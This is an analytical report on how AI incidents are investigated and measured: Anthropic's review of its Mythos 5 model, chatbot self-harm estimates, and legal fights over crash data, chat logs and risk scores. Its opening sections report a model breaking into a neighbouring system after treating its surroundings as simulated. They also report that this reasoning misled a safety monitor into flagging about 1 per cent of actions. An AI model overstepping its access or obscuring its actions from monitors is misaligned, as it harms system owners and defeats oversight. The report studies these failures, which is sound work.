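Anthropic could also look for causes in its training records, which OpenAI's outside investigators could not do. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It released the other version, partly because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it found no single root cause.

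### What an outsider can check

Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check the quotations, read what came before each decision and propose another interpretation. The other transcripts are not public, so readers have to trust Anthropic's account of them, which Anthropic has already corrected once. It first reported in the September assessment that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems, then changed this to one. Outsiders also cannot repeat the scan of 481 million transcripts, rerun the unreleased model or examine the models' internal activity.

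Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR gets an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI set. Anthropic does not say in its post whether it can redact METR's findings.

### Written reasoning and model internals as evidence

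A model's written reasoning can suggest a more specific explanation than SHAP and similar tools do, such as that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission. Investigators can then test that explanation. But the reasoning may omit a cause or justify an action that the model would have taken anyway. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their decisions.

A model's reasoning can mislead whoever reads it, including another AI system. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Investigators could guard against this by judging the actions before reading the reasoning.

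Researchers can also study the numerical activity inside a model as it works. Anthropic used one tool that translates this activity into sentences and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. Mythos 5 explicitly stated in its reasoning for 234 actions that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of these actions (19 per cent), the first tool's output described the surroundings as real. This suggests that the model may have had doubts it did not write down.

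Anthropic treats this evidence as weak. The first tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and some are ambiguous. Its description of the model as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time. Even an accurate description shows only that an idea was present in the model, not that it led to the action. To show that it did, researchers would have to change the internal activity, as Kirk and colleagues did with chatbots, and see whether the action changed too. Anthropic did not report trying this on these incidents.

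An explanation is more convincing when several kinds of evidence support it. For Opus 4.7, the written reasoning, the answers to follow-up questions and the reruns all point to an assumption of permission. For Mythos 5, they conflict. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but evidence against this barely changed what it did. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

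## One harm measured in several ways

Reconstructing a single incident can explain what one system did, but not whether such incidents are becoming more common. For chatbots and self-harm, two kinds of evidence on that question seem to conflict. The number of cases in news-based databases rose steeply from 2024 to 2025, while an estimate based on usage figures suggests that the share of conversations about suicide that chatbots mishandled fell sharply. Mengesha and colleagues examined both kinds of evidence to test their method of classifying harms.

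### From a question to a trajectory

The method starts with a question that must specify a population, an exposure, an event to count and a period. Here the researchers asked in how many conversations per calendar year a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If they had asked about teenagers who died, they would have counted a few people instead of millions of conversations.

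The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | A regulator or company publishes it, as with crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | No single source is complete |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Public figures do not support even a rough estimate |
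| 4 | Give no estimate | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or experts cannot agree |

The result is only as certain as the less certain of the two estimates. The analyst classifies the case by how the harm rate and exposure have changed.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue as before |

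A case cannot be classified if the evidence does not establish both directions. The labels do not describe the size of a harm, and a harm labeled "mitigating" can still hurt more people every year.

### The estimate for US users

No source counts the conversations in question, so Mengesha and colleagues used Tier 2 methods:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025) and filled in the months between with straight lines.
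2. They assumed that 18 per cent of these users were in the US.
3. They scaled the result up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75 to about 60 per cent.
4. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of users have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's estimate from October 2025.
5. They multiplied by the share of these conversations that ChatGPT's default model handles badly. They put this at 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

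| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Failing responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failures per exposed conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The last figure is 1.7 divided by 3, though the paper swaps the numerator and denominator. Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the classification is "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more failures in 2025 than in 2024.

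The annual totals hide a reversal. Applying the same steps to single months gives roughly these figures:

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weekly users, all chatbots | 34 million | 167 million | 243 million |
| Exposed conversations in the month | 220,000 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Share that fail | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Failures in the month | 130,000 | 650,000 | 130,000 |

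On these assumptions, failures increased fivefold by July 2025 and returned to their starting level by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A regulator who saw only the annual totals would conclude that failures were still increasing.

### What the incident databases show

The researchers also had a language model search the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD monitor for matching cases.

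| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD, individual cases after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 |

Six of the 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) do not describe an individual case. Three report safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give harmful answers. An entry on the Nomi companion chatbots is one example. The other three combine many cases or describe a general pattern.

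The language model estimated how many harms each entry covered, and its total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composites account for almost all of the increase. One, according to the AI Incident Database, concerns at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or sexualised portrayals of minors. That figure counts chatbots, not conversations, and nobody knows how many people used them.

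The other composite is the AI Incident Database (AIID) entry *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, which rests largely on the OpenAI post that also supplied the 0.15 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues note that the database total and the usage estimate point in the same direction, but this is weak support because the same post contributes to both. Their search procedure also requires at least three matches in each period to report a trend, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

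The OECD monitor has the same problem with composites, and many more duplicates. *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* (August 2025) and *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (December 2025) cover much the same subject. *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) is a new entry about deaths that had already led to lawsuits. The machine-written explanation in *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) presents OpenAI's data on signs of distress as a measure of harms that ChatGPT caused.

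Without the duplicates, composites and tests, individual cases tripled in both databases. Estimated exposure also tripled, which would suggest that the rate of recorded injuries stayed the same. But a rise from two cases to six is compatible with anything from a halving of the underlying number to a thirtyfold increase. The two databases also draw on many of the same news stories, so their agreement adds little evidence.

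The count for 2025 may also have been incomplete when Mengesha and colleagues searched in spring 2026, because editors add some incidents months after they happen. For example, the AIID's entry on a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026 is number 1783, so editors added it in August or later.

The databases and the usage estimate conflict mostly because they count different things. A conversation usually enters a database only after a death, a lawsuit or a test, whereas the usage estimate includes millions of conversations that nobody reported. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises official frameworks because they assess incidents one at a time, so they too can miss a harm that is small in each conversation but large in total. EU rules, by contrast, require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

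### One company's figures for every chatbot

The boldest assumption in the estimate is that OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot. The calculation treats Gemini, Character.AI and all the others as having improved by the same amount as ChatGPT, and in the same month, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that it matters more as ChatGPT's share of users shrinks. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026.

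If the other chatbots had instead kept failing in 60 per cent of these conversations throughout 2025, the year's total would have been about 5.2 million failures rather than 4 million, and the harm rate would have been 0.43 rather than 0.33. The rate would still have fallen from 0.60, because ChatGPT accounts for roughly two thirds of the use.

The estimate also treats all ages alike, although most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers. Suppose teenagers had 1.2 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025, and chatbots failed in 65 per cent of theirs, up from 60 per cent the year before. If the rate for adults had fallen to about 0.30, the overall rate would still be 0.33, and the classification would be "mitigating" even though teenagers were getting worse answers.

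Later tests suggest this concern is real. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that ChatGPT's new teen mode missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, used its own prompts and standards, so its figure is not comparable with the 8 per cent. Test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen mode, even when testers told ChatGPT they were 13. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says OpenAI has not disclosed how well it detects teenagers who give a false age. Without that information, a separate estimate for teenagers would miss an unknown number of them.

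### Failure rates from deliberately hard tests

The error rates of 60, 20 and 8 per cent come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests and do not represent average traffic. If chatbots fail a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. The trend would be the same, because the overestimate would affect both years equally.

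The trend would change if the improvement were smaller in real use. A drop in the failure rate from 60 to 8 per cent is a reduction of 87 per cent, but the clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a reduction of only 52 per cent. Applied to the original 60 per cent, that would leave a failure rate of 29 per cent. Using 29 per cent from August onwards would also give a harm rate of about 0.43 for 2025.

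OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives another reason to doubt the 8 per cent. It reports that safe responses improved by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The post does not give the starting score, but a score can rise by half only if it starts at 67 per cent or lower, so ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of these tests before the update. These tests were also hard, so a third is no better as an estimate for ordinary use, but the gap between a third and 8 per cent shows how much the measured failure rate depends on the choice of test.

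The remaining assumptions mainly affect the totals:

- OpenAI's 0.15 per cent covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The question covers anyone seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the true exposure is probably larger.
- OpenAI published that figure in October 2025, but the calculation applies it to every week since January 2024. If the true figure for 2024 was 0.10 per cent, that year had about 2.7 million exposed conversations and 1.6 million failures. The harm rate would still be 0.60.
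- The calculation counts one conversation per user per week. Some people have several, while a conversation that lasts three weeks counts three times.
- Anyone who uses two chatbots may count twice.

### What the 58.6 per cent means

The paper gives the classification as a set of weights: 58.6 per cent mitigating, 31.6 per cent unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent escalating. To calculate them, the analyst first chooses an uncertainty factor for each estimate. Mengesha and colleagues chose 2 for harm, which gives a 95 per cent range of 2 to 8 million failures in 2025, and 1.5 for exposure, which gives a range of 8 to 18 million conversations.

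A computer then draws random values for harm and exposure in both years and classifies each set of draws, counting any change of less than about 5 per cent as flat. With these inputs, exposure rises in almost every set. The harm rate falls in about 82 per cent of the sets, rises in about 14 per cent and stays flat in the rest.

The method then reduces both shares to allow for doubt about the direction. It subtracts the smaller share from the larger (82 − 14 = 68), divides that 68 per cent between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the ratio 82 to 14, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". This gives about 59, 10 and 32 per cent respectively. The 58.6 per cent is therefore lower than the model's own probability that the harm rate fell.

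The same procedure shows how much the classification depends on the assumptions about failure rates.

| Assumption for August to December 2025 | Harm rate, 2025 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.33 | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| Other chatbots do not improve | 0.43 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| Other chatbots do not improve, and ChatGPT's failure rate falls only to 29% | 0.49 | 18% | 72% | 10% |

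Changing one assumption is enough to make "unclassifiable" the leading result, although the estimated harm rate falls in every row.

The weights also depend on the uncertainty factors, which the researchers describe as rough estimates. The model draws harm and exposure independently, but here the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If the 0.15 per cent is too high, harm and exposure are both too high and the harm rate is unaffected, so independent draws overstate the uncertainty this figure adds. But a factor of 2 may be too small for failure rates taken from unrepresentative tests.

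The method gives a firmer result for self-driving cars, because companies have to report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven grew from 57 to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and the method assigned 91 per cent of the weight to "mitigating". That figure may be too high, because the looser reporting rules from June 2025 would have lowered that year's count even if the cars were no safer.

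### From a failing response to an injury

The question defines the harm as a failing response, but most of the 4 million failures may have injured nobody. Someone may ignore a bad answer or call a friend soon afterwards. In OpenAI's tests, a response fails if it does not fully meet the company's standards, so a failure can be less serious than encouraging self-harm. Anthropic notes that the right response is also not always clear-cut and that users' intentions are often ambiguous.

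A user's death does not establish that a chatbot's response failed. An AIID entry from August 2025 concerns Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. Her chat logs reportedly show that ChatGPT gave supportive advice and helped her draft a suicide note, but did not alert anyone who could intervene. Reviewers might disagree about whether some of those replies were wrong. Even if they agreed that all of them were, they would still have to establish whether better replies would have saved her.

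Nobody knows what share of failures leads to an injury, and the share may change as models improve. Suppose one failure in 10,000 contributed to an injury in 2024, for a total of 240 injuries. If the updates mostly fixed minor faults, such as leaving out a helpline number, the remaining failures would be more dangerous on average. If one failure in 5,000 contributed to an injury in 2025, there would have been 800 injuries. Injuries per million exposed conversations would have risen from 60 to 67, even though the rate of failing responses nearly halved.

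As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a full account would also subtract the harm that chatbots prevent. Some people may have found help because a chatbot urged them to, and neither the databases nor the failure count includes them. The chatbot trials are too small to measure either an increase or a decrease in suicide.

### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable

The chatbot estimate was possible because OpenAI had published figures on its users. The researchers had no usable measure of exposure for two deliberate harms, because attackers don't publish such figures and failed attacks often go unrecorded.

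It was unclear even whether harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms was rising or falling. Verizon, a telecoms company that collects data on security breaches, recorded 117 breaches at such firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 the year after. But breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and in most cases the size of the firm was unknown. The apparent fall at large firms could reflect differences in which organisations sent Verizon data each year. No source separated breaches that involved AI from those that did not.

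Harm from investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated video, images or voices) probably increased between 2024 and 2025. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but there is no matching figure for 2024 because the FBI first included a section on AI in its report for 2025. Many victims never complain, and others may not realise that a video was fake.

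To calculate a harm rate, the researchers would also have needed to know how many people scammers approached. Security companies report large increases in deepfakes, but their figures cover different things, such as face-swap attacks and fraud attempts at call centres. Mengesha and colleagues think exposure probably grew faster than harm, which would make the trend "mitigating", but they judged the evidence too weak to classify it formally. For cyberattacks, they suggest that the authorities that receive breach reports from financial firms may already hold enough data to classify the trend.

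## Cases in which the evidence was missing

When people dispute whether an AI system hurt someone, the decisive evidence often exists, but the injured person rarely has it. This was a problem in a fatal car crash, a killing, a welfare scandal, a series of wrongful arrests and an air strike on a school. The victims' side recovered the missing data in full only in the car crash.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

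On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

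The missing evidence was a "snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer compiles after a crash. Tesla can turn it into a video of what the car detected and planned to do. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how the plaintiffs got it. They asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla supplied camera footage and some logs, but maintained that the car had never sent it the complete snapshot. The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and that autumn their experts recovered the complete snapshot and proof that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

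Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known online as greentheonly found the data within minutes. The car had automatically marked its own copy for deletion once Tesla confirmed receipt. That copy had also survived a visit to a Tesla service centre, where a police investigator took the computers two months after the crash. Switching on the unit that held the copy could have started a software update and put the copy at risk. A technician testified that he had never switched the unit on, but Tesla later withdrew this testimony because other evidence showed that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

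Tesla says it made an honest mistake. Its staff searched its servers using two identifiers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had not sent one. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The plaintiffs' lawyers believe that Tesla hid the data deliberately. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence of that. She ruled that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the related costs, but she refused to treat Autopilot as proven defective. At the trial that summer, a Tesla software engineer gave testimony indicating that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Nobody has publicly established who did so or why.

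In October 2025, a Florida state judge ruled that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two orders from 2023 to produce documents (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had finally handed over 123,000 pages that July, in a format that the judge called "virtually useless to the plaintiffs", according to *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes the finding of "willful" violations to the trial judge in the $243M case, but it comes from this separate lawsuit.

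The recovered data showed the Key Largo jury that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 160 feet of hard braking on a dry road, so the car might just have stopped in time if it had braked fully as soon as it detected the vehicle. If it had braked only when it detected the pedestrian, it would still have been going more than 30 mph on impact.

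Both sides used the same video. Smith argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both arguments could be right. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by business groups, adds that McGee was accelerating, which overrode the car's safety features.

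In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The percentage is the jury's judgement about one crash, so it doesn't measure how often Autopilot contributes to crashes.

The dispute over the data may have influenced the award. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports Tesla's complaint that the plaintiffs' lawyers had "led the jury astray" by suggesting it had hidden or lost evidence. Yet, as Tesla (2025) pointed out in its post-trial motion, the judge had ruled that its handling of data after the crash was not sufficiently connected to the injuries to support punitive damages.

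Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

### The chat history in the Adams case

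In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that the chatbot had intensified his delusions and directed them at his mother.

The estate of Soelberg's mother, Adams, says that OpenAI has declined to provide his full chat history. Adams never used ChatGPT, so she left no chats. Most of what the public knows comes from YouTube videos in which Soelberg scrolls through his conversations. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill and affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him. The public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother.

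The videos are good evidence that ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's delusions, but he chose what to show, so they are not a reliable record of what else he discussed with it. He may never have mentioned violence to ChatGPT, or he may have left those conversations out. The full logs could show whether he mentioned it and, if so, how ChatGPT replied. Judging what he would have done without ChatGPT would also require his medical history and accounts from people who knew him.

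Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* reports that OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings. OpenAI did not address the merits of the claims. Its position on such records is clearer from another lawsuit, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the Raine family's complaint quoted selected chats that needed more context. Citing privacy, the company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

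Soelberg's estate has brought its own lawsuit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the Adams case, but he refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The same chat logs may therefore be needed to answer both questions, although the ruling did not concern access to them.

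### Risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits and ordered many to repay everything they had received. Some lost their homes or jobs. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave childcare benefit applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials had no information about why an application had scored highly. Parents could not find out either, and when some asked for their files, they received pages of blacked-out text. A judge hearing a parent's appeal could examine the authority's decision but not the score that had led to the review.

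The evidence came out slowly, through parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator. The regulator found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

The finding established a violation of rights, but not how many families lost money because of the model. Investigators had also selected many parents in other ways, such as by checking everyone who used a suspected childcare agency. The repayments were severe because of a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. A parent would need the original inputs and the old model to show that nationality had triggered a particular review.

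### Arrests that left out the face search

In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for stealing designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The detective who requested the warrant wrote that a "credible source" had identified Reid. Kashmir Hill and Ryan Mac of the New York Times reported in 2023 that the source was facial recognition software, which searches a collection of photographs for possible matches to a face.

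The sheriff's office that sought the warrant knew about the search, but the judge who signed the warrant could not have learned of it from the document. The omission matters because a match is only a lead. Software that searches millions of photographs may return somebody who looks very like the thief even when the thief's picture is not among them. A witness who then picks that person out of a line-up may only be confirming the resemblance.

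Other police forces have left out the same information. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations that used the software. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or credited a witness. The known wrongful arrests are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many arrests began with a face search.

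### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the US military used Maven, an AI-assisted targeting system made by the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

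Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

The Pentagon had not released the official findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which of several explanations is correct. An old database entry may have listed the school as a military site, and people may have approved the strike without any AI recommendation. Maven may have recommended the target using the same old entry. Or the system may have displayed a warning that an officer dismissed. To find out, an investigator would need the target's history in the system, the dates of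 the images, any recommendation and the record of who approved the strike.

The pace of the strikes is only weak evidence that people relied too much on AI. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams could have worked at once, and planners may have checked some targets weeks earlier.

### Five kinds of gap

These cases involve five kinds of evidence gap, and some involve more than one.

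| Gap | Example | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | A log that never stored the inputs behind a welfare risk score | A duty to log, for future cases; a legal presumption, for past ones |
| Deleted | The copy of the snapshot in Tesla's central database | A duty to keep logs; a surviving copy; a legal presumption |
| Withheld | The full Soelberg chats; the Pentagon's findings on Minab | Court-ordered disclosure, where a court has the power |
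| AI's role not noted | The face search behind Reid's arrest | A duty to record the use of AI and tell the people affected |
| Never looked for | The effect of nationality on Dutch parents, until outsiders investigated | Audits and inspections that do not depend on a complaint |

The first entry is partly hypothetical, because it is not clear which of the Dutch model's inputs the authority stored. The same doubt often arises at the start of a dispute, when a claimant who receives nothing may not know whether the record never existed, someone deleted it or the company is withholding it. The Benavides plaintiffs could tell which was true only because a second copy had survived in the car.

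### Duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system in areas such as welfare or hiring makes or helps make a decision about them. With such a notice, the single mother in the invented benefits office would have known that she had a score and could ask about it.

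The rules are more specific for systems that identify people remotely by their faces. These systems' logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Police in the EU who use such a system on recorded images must note each use in the case file. A rule like this could have prevented the omission in Reid's case if the detective had followed it and the judge had seen the file.

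The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027. They would not have applied to most of the cases here even if they had been in force. The Act does not cover American police forces and excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Most of its requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety rules, and a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Of the five cases, the duties would most clearly have applied to the Dutch risk model.

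Even there, six months could be too short. Many Dutch parents learned years later that something had gone wrong, and by then a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them. An easy improvement would be to suspend deletion whenever someone complains, appeals or reports an injury, though this would not help people who do not yet know they have been harmed.

Keeping all records for ten years would preserve the evidence but put people's privacy at risk. The logs of a welfare model contain incomes, addresses and family details, and a chatbot's logs may contain a user's private thoughts. A thief could steal them, or the operator could use them for another purpose. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. An operator could reduce the risk by encrypting old logs and allowing access only after a complaint or a court order.

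### Court-ordered disclosure

A court can order a company to hand over records that it has but does not want to share. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge gave the company about a week to provide the ex-boyfriend's chat logs to her lawyers. The order shows that a third party can obtain a user's conversations, which is what the Adams estate wants, but the judge in the Adams case does not have to rule the same way.

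Disclosure can also cover enough conversations to estimate a rate. News organisations and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI had a sample of 20 million conversations and wanted to give them only the ones that involved their works. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order to produce the whole anonymised sample, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The whole sample is needed to estimate how common such conversations are.

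OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds, and the people whose conversations are in the sample are not parties to the lawsuit. *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found the original order had not ignored their privacy or the less burdensome options. Removing names helps, but people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail for a reader to recognise them. Courts can reduce that risk by letting only lawyers and experts read the records, or by sealing them.

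Some conversations are protected for other reasons. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), a New York judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in June 2026 because the user had been researching a lawsuit. That protection would not obviously apply to Soelberg's chats, which nobody has described as legal research.

Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This objection is stronger for a model's weights than for a record of one crash or conversation. A New Jersey appeals court faced the issue in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), in which police had used facial recognition to identify a robbery suspect. It ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software, including its error rates, to use in challenging the identification. A judge can let the defendant have such material while limiting who else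 sees it.

But a defendant can ask for error rates only if he knows that the police used the software, and Reid's warrant would not have told him. Disclosure is also slow and expensive. The Benavides plaintiffs recovered the data about 17 months after asking for it, and they needed the car's computers and a rare kind of expert to do so. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today because Tesla has tightened its controls. So future plaintiffs may depend more on what Tesla hands over.

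A court order cannot produce evidence that no longer exists. At most, it can allow an expert to search for other copies or draw conclusions from the loss.

### Presumptions of defect and cause

The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses some of the gaps that disclosure leaves. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and certain losses of property or data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

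A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the claimant still cannot prove the case directly, the court must presume certain facts in these situations:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
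| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

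The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

If a car sold in the EU in 2027 hit a pedestrian and the manufacturer ignored an order to produce the crash data, the court would presume that the car was defective, whether or not the manufacturer had acted in bad faith. In Florida, by contrast, Bloom refused to treat Autopilot as defective partly because the plaintiffs had not shown bad faith. The pedestrian would still have to establish that the defect caused the injury. If the alleged defect was a failure to brake for people, the court could presume this too, because being run over is a typical result of that defect.

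The directive requires manufacturers to disclose evidence "at their disposal", and a company could argue that this excludes a file it deleted years earlier. The claimant would then have to use the presumption for excessively difficult cases, which requires showing that a defect or causal link is likely. A manufacturer might therefore be better off deleting a damaging log than refusing to hand it over. National courts could prevent this by penalising deletion once a company knows of a claim. If the records never existed because the product lacked legally required logging, the court would presume a defect, since the directive's preamble treats such a product as breaking a safety rule.

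The directive could cover a case like Adams's in the EU, since victims do not have to be users of the product. It would not have helped the Dutch parents or Reid, because its list of damage does not include discrimination, purely financial loss or wrongful arrest. Their claims would depend on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive with some similar rules for such harms, but withdrew it in 2025.

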